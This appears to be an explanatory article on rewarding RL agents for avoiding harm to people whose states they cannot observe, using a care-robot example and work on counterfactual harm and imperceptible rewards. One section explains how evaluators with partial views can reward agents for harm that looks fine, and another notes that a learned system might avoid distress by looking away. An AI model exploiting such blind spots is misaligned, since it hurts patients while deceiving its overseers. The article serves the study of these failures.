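# Partial observability and reward design for avoiding harm to humans in reinforcement learning

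## Rewarding an agent for a human state it cannot see

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make a series of decisions. The software, called an agent, acts on its surroundings, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use these methods to control robots and to fine-tune language models, and in both uses the agent's actions can hurt people. A designer who wants to prevent that has to make the reward depend on whether people are in pain, at risk, misled or otherwise worse off. The agent cannot observe much of this. No sensor measures pain directly, and a chatbot has only the words its user types. Here, a hidden human state is a fact about a person that the reward depends on but the agent cannot observe.

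Either the agent or the evaluator, the person whose judgements train it, may lack the information. A care robot may not know whether its patient is in pain. The evaluator may not see what the agent did or what resulted, even when the agent had all the facts. The two cases are mathematically similar but lead to different failures.

The standard model of the decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. Only the present state and action matter for what happens next; how the world got there makes no difference. A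 policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward of a whole course of events, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. This discounting is harmless when the reward is for reaching a goal. But an injury that enters the reward only after 500 steps counts for less than 1% of its nominal weight, so the discount factor affects how much weight the agent gives to slow harms.

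Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. It depends on what that best policy is allowed to know, especially when states are hidden.

### Beliefs in place of states

An MDP takes for granted that the agent always knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. These probabilities form the observation model. The agent cannot look up the state, so it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

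b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that made the observation probable and less to the rest, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's past that is relevant to the present state, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, so the agent can plan from the belief alone. The POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs.

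This method is exact but unusable for large problems. Murphy calls computing the belief and the resulting optimal policy "wildly intractable". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) add that when there is no limit on the number of steps, finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general, even when the whole model is known. Practical systems use approximations, such as neural networks that keep some memory of past observations. Small problems still show most clearly how a hidden state affects a reward.

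### A care robot and a pain alarm

A care robot at a patient's bedside can lift the patient or stop. The reward for lifting is +1 if the patient is not in pain and −20 if the patient is. The reward for stopping is 0. One patient in ten is in pain. Before deciding, the robot can hear whether a pain alarm sounds, which happens in 80% of cases of pain and 10% of other cases. These numbers are invented, but the alarm is similar to the crying in *Crying Baby*, a textbook POMDP in which a caregiver has to infer whether a baby is hungry. In that problem, a hungry baby cries 80% of the time when ignored, and a sated baby cries 10% of the time.

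Each visit involves a single decision, and the patient's condition does not change before it, so we can omit the transition function and the discount factor. The rest of the Bayes' rule calculation fits in a table.

| | Alarm | Silence | No alarm fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in pain | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Patient not in pain | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Belief in pain | 47% | 2.4% | 10% |
| Expected value of lifting | −8.9 | +0.49 | −1.1 |
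| Best action | stop | lift | stop |

The first two rows give the share of all visits that fall in each cell. The agent's belief that the person is in pain is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or 2.4%, after silence and 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, after an alarm. Lifting has a positive expected value only when the probability of pain is below 1 in 21, about 4.8%. The prior of 10% is above that threshold, and silence lowers the belief below it.

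The alarm column also shows why the robot needs the whole belief. After an alarm, the patient is still more likely not to be in pain (53%) than to be in pain (47%). A robot that treated the most probable state as certain would therefore lift, with an expected value of −8.9. Kaelbling and colleagues warn against this shortcut in general, and it is worst when a rare state is very bad, as is usually the case with harm.

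With the alarm, the robot lifts in the 83% of visits that are silent and stops in the others, for an expected value of 0.83 × 0.49, or 0.41 per visit. Without it, the robot should stop every time, for a value of 0. The alarm's information is therefore worth 0.41 per visit, and if getting the reading took time or energy, the robot should still get it as long as doing so reduced its reward by less than that. Actions that gather information require no special category in a POMDP. Asking the patient a question, for example, is an ordinary action that reduces reward and changes the robot's belief.

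A perfect pain sensor would raise the value by 0.49, to 0.9. Of that increase, 0.09 would come from eliminating false alarms, which cause the robot to leave some comfortable patients unlifted, and 0.40 from detecting pain that the alarm misses. So the best policy available to this robot still hurts someone in 2 out of 100 visits. Its regret is zero relative to the best policy that can use only the alarm, but that does not show whether this rate of harm is acceptable.

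### Paying for readings and paying for beliefs

The designer has to turn these values into a signal that a training program can compute, and the program cannot detect pain either. The simplest option is an observation-based reward, calculated from sensor readings or ratings. Suppose the designer gives +1 for lifting while the alarm is silent, −20 for lifting while it sounds and 0 for stopping. A robot trained on this reward learns the right policy, which is to lift when the alarm is silent and otherwise stop. But the reward comes to 0.83 per visit while the true value is 0.41, because it counts every lift without an alarm as a success, even when the patient is in pain. The robot would still receive +1 for each of these lifts if the alarm's battery ran out, or if the robot had switched the alarm off.

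A belief-based reward is the expected value of the true reward under the agent's belief:

r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

For a lift after silence, this gives 0.976 × 1 + 0.024 × (−20), which is the +0.49 in the table. The dead battery does less damage here if the observation model accounts for it. A dead alarm is silent whether or not the patient is in pain, so the belief that the patient is in pain stays at 10%, lifting is worth −1.1, and the robot stops.

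Kaelbling and colleagues, who give the formula, concede that it looks odd because it seems to reward the agent for "merely believing" that things are going well. Their defence depends on the assumption that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world. The belief then equals the true probabilities, and the reward equals the true expected reward.

In a ward where many patients suffer quietly, the alarm might catch only 40% of pain instead of 80%. Silence then leaves a 6.9% chance of pain, and lifting is worth −0.45. A robot whose observation model still assumes 80% computes +0.49 and lifts. Lifting after silence is worthwhile only if the alarm catches at least about 60% of cases, and the robot could not tell from its rewards that the alarm falls short of this. Taking a second reading may not fix the problem. A second silence would lower the robot's estimate of the chance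 of pain from 2.4% to about 0.5%, but only if it assumes that the two readings err independently. If the alarm misses a patient because that patient never groans, the second silence adds no information.

Carr and colleagues call it a strong assumption that anyone would know such probabilities, and their own method tracks only which states are possible, not how probable each one is. The probabilities may be measurable for a robot in a laboratory. For pain, distress or deception, measuring how often a signal misses the state requires some other way of finding out the state, and designers seldom have one.

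### A price on harm or a limit on it

The example treats harm as a penalty of −20 that is added to the other rewards. A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. If somebody raised the reward for a comfortable lift from 1 to 18 and left the penalty unchanged, the robot would start lifting patients while the alarm was sounding. The example also counts any pain during a lift as harm, whereas under counterfactual definitions it would matter whether the patient would have hurt anyway.

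The alternative is to leave harm out of the reward and count it as a separate cost with a limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the usual definition of this constrained MDP: find the policy π with the highest expected return J_R(π) among those whose expected total cost J_C(π) is at most d. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the robot lifts a patient in pain. The policy of lifting whenever the patient is silent then has an expected cost of 0.02 per visit. If the hospital accepts no more than 0.01, the robot may lift on only half of the silent visits, chosen at random.

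No penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. With any penalty between about 1.1 and 40.5 the robot lifts after every silence, and above 40.5 it never lifts. At exactly 40.5, every rate of lifting after silence scores the same. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes this problem in deep learning generally. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between harm and performance and only indirectly determines the level of harm, so finding a coefficient that gives the desired level takes trial and error. In one of the paper's cases, searching for a coefficient that would make at least half of a neural network's parameters zero took seven full training runs. The paper also objects to penalties on grounds of accountability, because lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit visibly changes the requirement.

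Training methods partly blur the distinction between rewards and constraints, because ordinary algorithms need a single number to maximize. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the common solution, a weighted sum of the reward and the constraint terms, and notes that the weights are difficult to choose. Its method adjusts them during the run, lowering a weight when the agent does better than the limit requires and raising it when the agent falls short. The designer still specifies the limit, and the weights are a means of meeting it. Other methods penalize only the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty of this type generally matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient grows without bound, and large coefficients make training noisier and policies overly conservative.

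For harms that nobody is entitled to trade away, a limit seems better than a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues themselves keep penalties for soft preferences and admit that a model that meets a limit in training may break it on new data. When the patient's state is hidden, the limit is also only as good as the observation model behind it. The robot calculates the cost of 0.02 by multiplying the prior by the alarm's miss rate, not by counting hurt patients, so on the ward of quiet sufferers it still calculates 0.02 when the true figure is 0.06. The limit also applies only to an average, so the worst cases need separate risk limits.

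### When the evaluator cannot see

The care robot's designer could at least write down that pain costs 20 times what a lift is worth. For much of what people want from a chatbot nobody can write such a number, and developers learn the reward from human judgements instead. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Developers now combine it with supervised training on examples and with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that a person who compares two courses of events, with returns G₁ and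 G₂, prefers the first with probability

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where β says how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows it becomes certain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this as the two-option case of the Boltzmann model, in which a person perceives the worth of each option with some noise; statisticians know the two-option case as the Bradley–Terry model. From enough choices a program can work backwards to the differences in return. People do not in fact choose this way, and *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) warns that current methods suffer badly when their assumptions about human feedback are false.

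The formula also assumes that the person saw what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, weaken this assumption with a model in which the agent sees the full state but the evaluator sees only observations. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares expected returns under that belief, so the evaluator's estimates replace the true returns G₁ and G₂ in the formula.

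Suppose an evaluator who knows how the alarm behaves compares two recordings of the care robot, with β = 1. One shows a lift with no alarm, during which the patient was in pain, and the other shows the robot stopping. An evaluator who knew about the pain would compare −20 with 0 and prefer the lift about twice in a billion comparisons. This evaluator hears no alarm, puts the chance of pain at 2.4%, compares +0.49 with 0, and prefers the lift 62% of the time. Although the evaluator has reasoned correctly from the recording, a preference for the lift goes into the training data as evidence that this lift was good.

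A better sensor on the robot would fix the first kind of blindness but not the second. It would make the robot's belief more accurate and raise its value from 0.41 towards 0.9. But if the robot could sense pain perfectly and were still trained on ratings of silent recordings, a silent lift would earn the same reward whether or not the patient was suffering. The robot would lift in both cases and still hurt 2 patients in every 100 visits, even though its sensor detected the pain.

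## How harm is defined when the person's state is hidden

The care robot receives its penalty of −20 even for patients who would have hurt just as much in bed. In 2022, two groups of researchers published formal definitions of harm that could distinguish these patients from those hurt by the lift itself. Both definitions compare what happened to the person with a baseline, but they use different baselines, and each group has found cases in which the other's definition gives strange results.

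### Comparing an action with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from an idea that philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. To calculate what would have happened, they use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes. For a single decision the model needs a context x (whatever is already settled when the agent acts, such as a medical history), an action a, an outcome y and a noise term e, which stands for everything else that affects the outcome:

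y = f(a, x, e)

The noise term varies from person to person but is fixed for any one person on one occasion. If we keep its value and change the action, the equation gives the outcome that person would have had. We cannot get this outcome from the outcome frequencies for each action, because those come from different people.

The designer also has to supply a utility function U(a, x, y), which measures how well off the person is, and a default action ā to compare with. Once action a has led to outcome y, the harm is

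h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here Y_ā is the outcome under the default action, and the sum runs over its possible values y*. The probability depends on the actual outcome because that outcome is evidence about the person's noise term. The maximum removes the cases in which the person would have been no better off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, b. Averaging over the outcomes that an action might have gives its expected harm and benefit before the agent takes it, and the two account for the whole difference in expected utility:

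E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm itself, and will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both lead to 80% survival, since half of the patients whom the gentle treatment fails to cure recover anyway. The model assumes that three facts about a patient are independent of one another: whether the patient would recover unaided, whether the gentle treatment works on them, and whether they are allergic to the risky one. Out of every 100 patients, this gives:

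| | Gentle treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the gentle treatment has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. The risky treatment has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so a reward for survival cannot distinguish between them.

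To make an agent prefer the gentle treatment, Richens and colleagues subtract harm a second time:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

The agent then needs 1 + λ units of benefit to offset each unit of harm. Any λ above zero is enough to decide between these two treatments, but in general λ is as hard to set as any other penalty coefficient. A designer could limit expected harm instead.

Harm aversion is different from ordinary caution. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a trade that earns a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never adds the $10 trade, however large the penalty. It either increases the stake or cancels the investment, because it penalizes market swings that would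 have happened anyway in the same way as swings it causes. A harm-averse assistant adds the trade, but only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

The paper also applies the objective to a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, a drug for psychotic disorders. The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. The lower dose reduces the average improvement by 2% and the expected harm by 90%. These figures rely on the model's assumption that a patient's random noise would be the same at every dose, which no trial can check.

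### Harm that would have happened anyway

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of well-being that the person could expect. In their definition, an action harms a person if the outcome's utility is below d and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They call the harm strict if the alternative would not in fact have turned out even worse.

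Much depends on what "caused" means. The simplest test is whether the outcome would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. The paper uses a more elaborate test from Halpern's earlier work, which can hold some other facts as they actually were while changing the action.

The two tests give different results in cases of pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome before another can. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after misidentifying it as a rebel camp. The real rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway. If the default action is not to bomb, the refugees die in either case, so the formula for h gives a harm of zero. The causal definition can hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. Given that fact, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths. If the default utility is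 that of staying alive, it also harmed them.

An agent trained on the plain formula could hurt people without penalty whenever it expected somebody else to hurt them as badly. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem with a version of their formula that counts only some causal paths. When Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have, this version ignores the path from Alice's theft to Eve's decision, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

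Somebody then has to choose the paths, and the causal model does not determine which ones. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The equations are the same in both stories, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues accept this and choose the paths case by case. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom and no principle for using it.

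Their own definition also leaves some freedom in choosing which options the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. They try only to state exactly what this dispute is about, not to resolve it.

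### Failing to help

Both definitions need a baseline, or default, that comes from outside the mathematics. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. It is natural to say that this harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe, because the default is different. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about a patient who dies untreated. A passing stranger who did nothing merely failed to help, because the default is no treatment, but a doctor who did nothing harmed the patient, because the default is the standard treatment.

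For the care robot, the choice of default determines which actions count as harmless. The default action always has zero expected harm because harm is measured against that action's own outcome. If the default is to stop, a robot that stops and leaves a fallen patient on the floor has caused no harm under this definition. It may lose reward for failing to help, but a limit on harm does not require it to act.

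Beckers and colleagues object that the formula can miss harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero, although the drug plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do, so one should compare the drug with no treatment. That deals with the case, but a designer may then need several defaults for the same decision.

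A default utility has its own problems. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and that Eve then robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had a club. Eve harmed Bob only if the default utility is higher than his utility when robbed. But then, on this definition, Alice harmed him too, since giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. If harm is measured against a default action instead, Alice's default is to keep her clubs, so she did no harm.

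The counterfactual formula is easier to use in a reward signal because it gives an expected amount that a program can maximize or limit. The causal definition gives a yes or no answer, although its authors develop a quantitative version elsewhere. Checking whether the causal definition is met is also intractable in general, but they expect the models that matter for harm to be small enough for a program to check every possibility. That seems plausible for an inquiry after an accident, but much less so for a robot that makes thousands of decisions a day. The plain counterfactual formula does not handle pre-emption, so a designer who uses it still has to deal with that problem.

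### What perfect sensors would miss

A hospital could record every death accurately and still not know how many patients died because of the risky treatment but would have lived without it. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. A trial shows that 50 in 100 patients survive untreated and 80 in 100 survive with the treatment. The treatment harms nobody if the allergy affects only patients who would have died anyway, but it kills 20 in 100 if the allergy affects only patients who would have recovered. The figure of 10 in the table comes from assuming that the allergy and the ability to recover are independent.

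For outcomes that are simply good (1) or bad (0), with a utility of 1 or 0, the trial data give these bounds:

max{0, P(Y_ā = 1) − P(Y_a = 1)} ≤ E[h] ≤ min{P(Y_ā = 1), P(Y_a = 0)}

Both treatments have a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.2. Treating more patients would make the estimates of the survival rates more precise but would not narrow this range.

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as ordinary rewards and reward models fitted to human ratings do. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in the environment would make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent trained again from scratch. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least the same expected utility and less expected harm. The result holds when the default action and at least two others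 have overlapping ranges of utility, so that none of them is better whatever happens.

The proof constructs two environments in which every action has the same outcome frequencies, but one action does more harm in one environment than in the other. A factual objective ranks the actions identically in both, so it must be wrong in one of them. For example, doctors who rate outcomes might learn to mark down deaths after the risky treatment. In a new group of patients, the gentle treatment might kill some who would have recovered, while the allergy affects only those who were dying anyway. Survival could stay at 80% for both treatments, and the ratings would still favour the gentle one even though it does more harm.

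The theorem proves that such a change exists, not that it is likely. The comparison with the harm-averse objective is also somewhat uneven, because that objective passes the same test in every environment only because the agent is assumed to know the new causal model. An agent that had to learn the model from outcomes would face the same range of 0 to 0.2.

Measurements taken before the action can help determine harm when later ones cannot. If a blood test identified the patients who would recover unaided, the hospital could measure what share of them die under each treatment. In the paper's example, 20% of them would die under the risky treatment and none under the gentle one, which gives the correct harms of 0.1 and 0. The upper and lower bounds on harm are also equal whenever the outcome of the default is certain. For example, if patients who stay in bed never hurt, all pain during a lift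 is harm.

Otherwise the designer has to make assumptions. One is that an action never makes anyone worse off than the default, which sets its harm to zero but only by assuming there is no danger. Another is that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. This second assumption fails if, for example, doctors give the risky treatment to patients who look sicker. Randomizing the treatments would fix that problem, but it would not change the range of 0 to 0.2.

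When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in the objective. The agent then never accepts more harm for a given benefit than λ allows, but it can be too cautious. With the upper bound of 0.2, both treatments score 0.8 − 0.2λ and doing nothing scores 0.5. If λ is above 1.5, the agent leaves everyone untreated, even though the gentle treatment harms nobody.

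The same gap affects the care robot. Suppose a perfect pain sensor showed that patients hurt in 2 out of 100 of the robot's lifting visits. The robot harms 1 in 100 and meets a limit of 0.01 if half of those patients would have hurt anyway, but it exceeds the limit if none would have. A reading taken just before the lift would help distinguish these cases, provided the pain would have stayed the same had the patient remained in bed. A designer can treat the noise term as part of the hidden state and compute expected harm as a belief-based reward. But the part of the belief that links one person's outcomes under different actions would come from assumptions, and later observations could not correct it.

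### Reading expected harm from behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how much an outside observer can learn from an agent's behaviour about the harm it expects to do. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that its beliefs about the effects of each action are accurate. The observer sees the agent's actions and their outcomes but not the model.

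Under these assumptions, the agent's expected harm must lie within the same bounds as before. The formula printed in the paper uses the probability of a good outcome where the derivation requires the probability of a bad one. It would therefore give both treatments a harm between 0.3 and 0.5, which is impossible for a treatment with 20% mortality. The corrected range is 0 to 0.2. Someone who sees a medical agent prescribe the risky treatment therefore cannot tell whether the agent expects to kill one patient in five who would otherwise have lived, or no such patients.

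Behaviour is still more informative about harm than about fairness. Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an agent believes that its decision would have turned out differently for a person of another sex or race. The range of possible answers to this question is always 1 wide on a utility scale from 0 to 1, so no behaviour could show that the agent is close to fair. Both results assume that the observer can measure the utility the agent is pursuing. If the agent has learned to pursue something else that correlated with this utility in training, the observer must also assume how closely the two are related.

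### What the word "pain" refers to

All of these definitions assume that the designer can specify which variable the utility depends on. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that specifying this variable is the harder part. He models a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world. Most variables in that model are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees and other people's happiness are both latent in this sense. What people value depends on the true state of such variables, not on anyone's estimates of them. For example, someone who wants a stranger to be happy does not merely want to believe that the stranger is happy.

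An AI system that learns from people's judgements gets only their estimates. Wentworth imagines a system that asks a person to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person marks down worlds whose news reports show mass graves, but does not notice when a genocide goes unreported. The system may then conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking the person to rank actions instead does not solve the problem, because the person would have to predict the results, and some actions may involve things the person has no concept of. Watching what people do has similar limits, because their choices also depend on their estimates and give no evidence of how much they value things they cannot affect.

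A person may care about a latent variable that corresponds to nothing in the world, such as the happiness of ghosts, so more feedback would not be enough. An AI that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly, but the AI's own, better model may not contain the variable that the person cares about. Wentworth regards this as the main conceptual obstacle to making AI systems pursue what people value.

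Pain is a much better candidate than ghosts, since few people doubt that it exists and patients can often report it. But the care robot's model might have variables for groans, heart rate and muscle tension and none for pain, so the designer would have to say which combination of them counts as pain. Dignity is even harder to define, because two people may agree on every physical fact about a patient and still disagree about whether the patient has lost it.

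In a reply to *The Pointers Problem*, the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy sketches a formal way to attach a reward to such a variable. It starts from a coarse model in the person's own terms, which has states such as "in pain" and "not in pain" and leaves open much about how they change. A function r assigns rewards to these coarse states. The agent considers many detailed models of the world, each with a map ι from its states to the coarse ones, and the reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). As the agent learns, it can move from one detailed model to another, and its reward still refers to pain.

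Kosoy takes up a point made by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, whose posts gave Wentworth the name of the problem. Demski argued that the AI should adopt the person's utility function and also their prior, which is the probabilities they give to the possible models before seeing any evidence. Running the AI would then be a reasonable choice from the person's point of view. The AI could still do better than the person because it would have different sensors and more computing power.

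This construction requires a coarse model loose enough to fit whatever the agent discovers. If the model includes ghosts, for example, it would have to be made to fit a world that has none. Kosoy also leaves open what an agent can learn when two detailed models predict the same observations but differ in the hidden variable. This case is central to harm, because a patient who suffers in silence may produce the same readings as one who is comfortable.

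### Sympathy as a reward

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a "sympathy reward", which depends on the agent's own model of a person's feelings. A care robot with this reward would lose reward whenever its model implied that the patient was suffering, and gain reward when the model implied relief. This resembles a belief-based reward, except that the agent learns how groans and facial expressions relate to feelings instead of receiving an observation model from the designer. The reward could therefore become more accurate as the agent understood people better.

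The pointers problem remains, because the designer now has to find the part of a trained system that represents the patient's feelings and connect the reward to it. If that part represents something slightly different, such as how upset the patient looks, the robot will optimize for that instead. Errors in the agent's model also become errors in its reward, as on the ward of quiet sufferers.

An agent that computes its belief correctly cannot avoid distress by ignoring the patient, because a robot that ignores the alarm still believes there is a 10% chance of pain. But a learned system may represent feelings only for people it is attending to, and such a system could avoid distress by looking away.

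Finally, suffering is not the same as harm. A sympathy reward falls by the same amount whether the robot or the illness caused the pain. This gives the robot a reason to relieve pain it did not cause, which a limit on harm does not. But it also makes the reward a factual objective, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies. The reward can also miss harms such as deception, because a deceived patient may feel well.

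## What theory says about learning an unseen reward

Even after a designer has defined harm, an agent trained on that definition may never receive the resulting reward, because nobody can observe the state that the reward depends on. The agent can then learn to act well only if it has another way to find out how good its actions were. Theorists have worked out in some detail when such a way exists and how much relying on it slows learning.

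### When no experiment helps

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small problem that no agent can learn. There are two actions and two hypotheses. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0. Under the other, the results are swapped. The agent knows what each state is worth but gets the same observation in both states. We can picture a hospital bed with two positions, one of which hurts the patient, who looks and sounds the same in both.

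The agent can change the position at any time, so no mistake is permanent. But nothing it does produces evidence for either hypothesis, and the best policy under one is the worst under the other. An agent that initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50% will still do so after a million steps.

A belief-based reward does not help, although it can hide the problem from the designer. Replacing the true reward with its expected value leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, because the two rewards have the same average. In this example the expected reward is ½ at every step, whatever the agent does. The replacement does change the Bayesian regret, the measure Kosoy uses, which is regret averaged over the prior. If the starting state is worth ½ and γ is 0.99, a reference agent that knows the true environment earns ½ + γ/(1 − γ), or 99.5, and the learner's expected return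 is 50, so the regret is 49.5. After the replacement, the reference agent also earns ½ per step, since the new reward depends only on what an agent could have observed, and the regret is zero. A designer who looked only at the regret would conclude that the agent had nothing left to learn, even if it was keeping the patient in the painful position.

Research on partial monitoring, which studies repeated decisions with limited feedback and no changing state, has a matching result. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) notes that if no combination of actions can reveal which option is better, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More experience therefore does not bring the agent's worst-case regret per round closer to zero.

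### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy solves this by restricting the rewards that a designer may specify. An ordinary state is a label in a model, and two labels can have different rewards without any observable difference. An instrumental state is instead a set of predictions that gives the probabilities of the observations that would follow every sequence of actions. Two situations with the same predictions are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

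An instrumental reward function R assigns a number to each of these states. It has to be continuous, which means that observations far enough in the future make almost no difference to it. It also has to satisfy

R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = pR(θ) + (1 − p)R(θ′)

for any two instrumental states θ and θ′ and any probability p. The agent cannot distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery between them, so the mixture must be worth what the lottery is worth.

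Kosoy then proves that these reward functions correspond to experiments. An experiment is a policy that is certain to end and a bounded score computed from what the agent observed. The expected score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment whose individual scores lie between −2 and 2. The score from a single run can therefore be far from the true reward, but the average over many runs from the same state approaches it.

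Asking a patient about pain is an experiment in this sense. A patient who suffers in silence but would say so if asked is in a different instrumental state from a comfortable patient, even if the two look identical until then. But if no question, scan or later event could reveal the pain, the reward cannot depend on it. Kosoy compares a reward that did to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to the world. The comparison fits pain less well, because a patient who cannot communicate may still be suffering, and the restriction makes learning possible partly by leaving such patients out.

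An agent can run an experiment to estimate the reward of its current state, but the experiment may ruin that state. For example, waking patients to ask whether they are sleeping well disrupts their sleep. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look at the metal, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and destroys the paperclips. The agent has to look often enough to learn which levers work and then keep the shutter closed.

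Kosoy also proves a regret bound for a simpler case, in which the agent sees the whole state but does not know its reward. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which balls are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier. With a suitable policy, the average loss per step approaches zero as the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), gets longer. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound on this loss is proportional to the inverse cube root of the horizon, or to the inverse square root when rewards are visible. Making the horizon 1,000 times longer therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about 10, compared with about 32 for visible rewards. The bound is weaker when experiments take longer or the set of possible reward functions is more complex.

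### Death and other traps

The regret bound assumes there are no traps, which are mistakes the agent can never make up for. More exactly, the total reward the agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best must stay finite as the horizon grows.

A patient's death violates this assumption. If the reward depends on the patient's wellbeing, the loss continues for as long as the patient would have lived well, and no later action recovers it. Death is easy to observe, but that does not make the loss recoverable. An agent cannot safely learn by trial and error whether a drug is fatal, because the experiment, though very informative, could kill someone. Trial and error also fails for the bed with two positions, which has no traps but allows no informative experiment.

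Kosoy mainly discusses the agent's own death. For example, a bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet with its own body to save its client. If the robot receives the same blank observation from then on whether the client lives or dies, the two outcomes are the same instrumental state and have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer a sacrifice that saves the client to one that fails.

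One way around this is to drop the learning guarantee and require only that the agent maximize expected reward under its prior. The reward can then depend on things that nobody will observe, but the agent is not guaranteed to behave well in any particular environment, and computing the policy is intractable. Kosoy also suggests having the agent defer to an advisor who knows where the traps are, but leaves the proof for this kind of reward to later work.

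### Paying to see the reward

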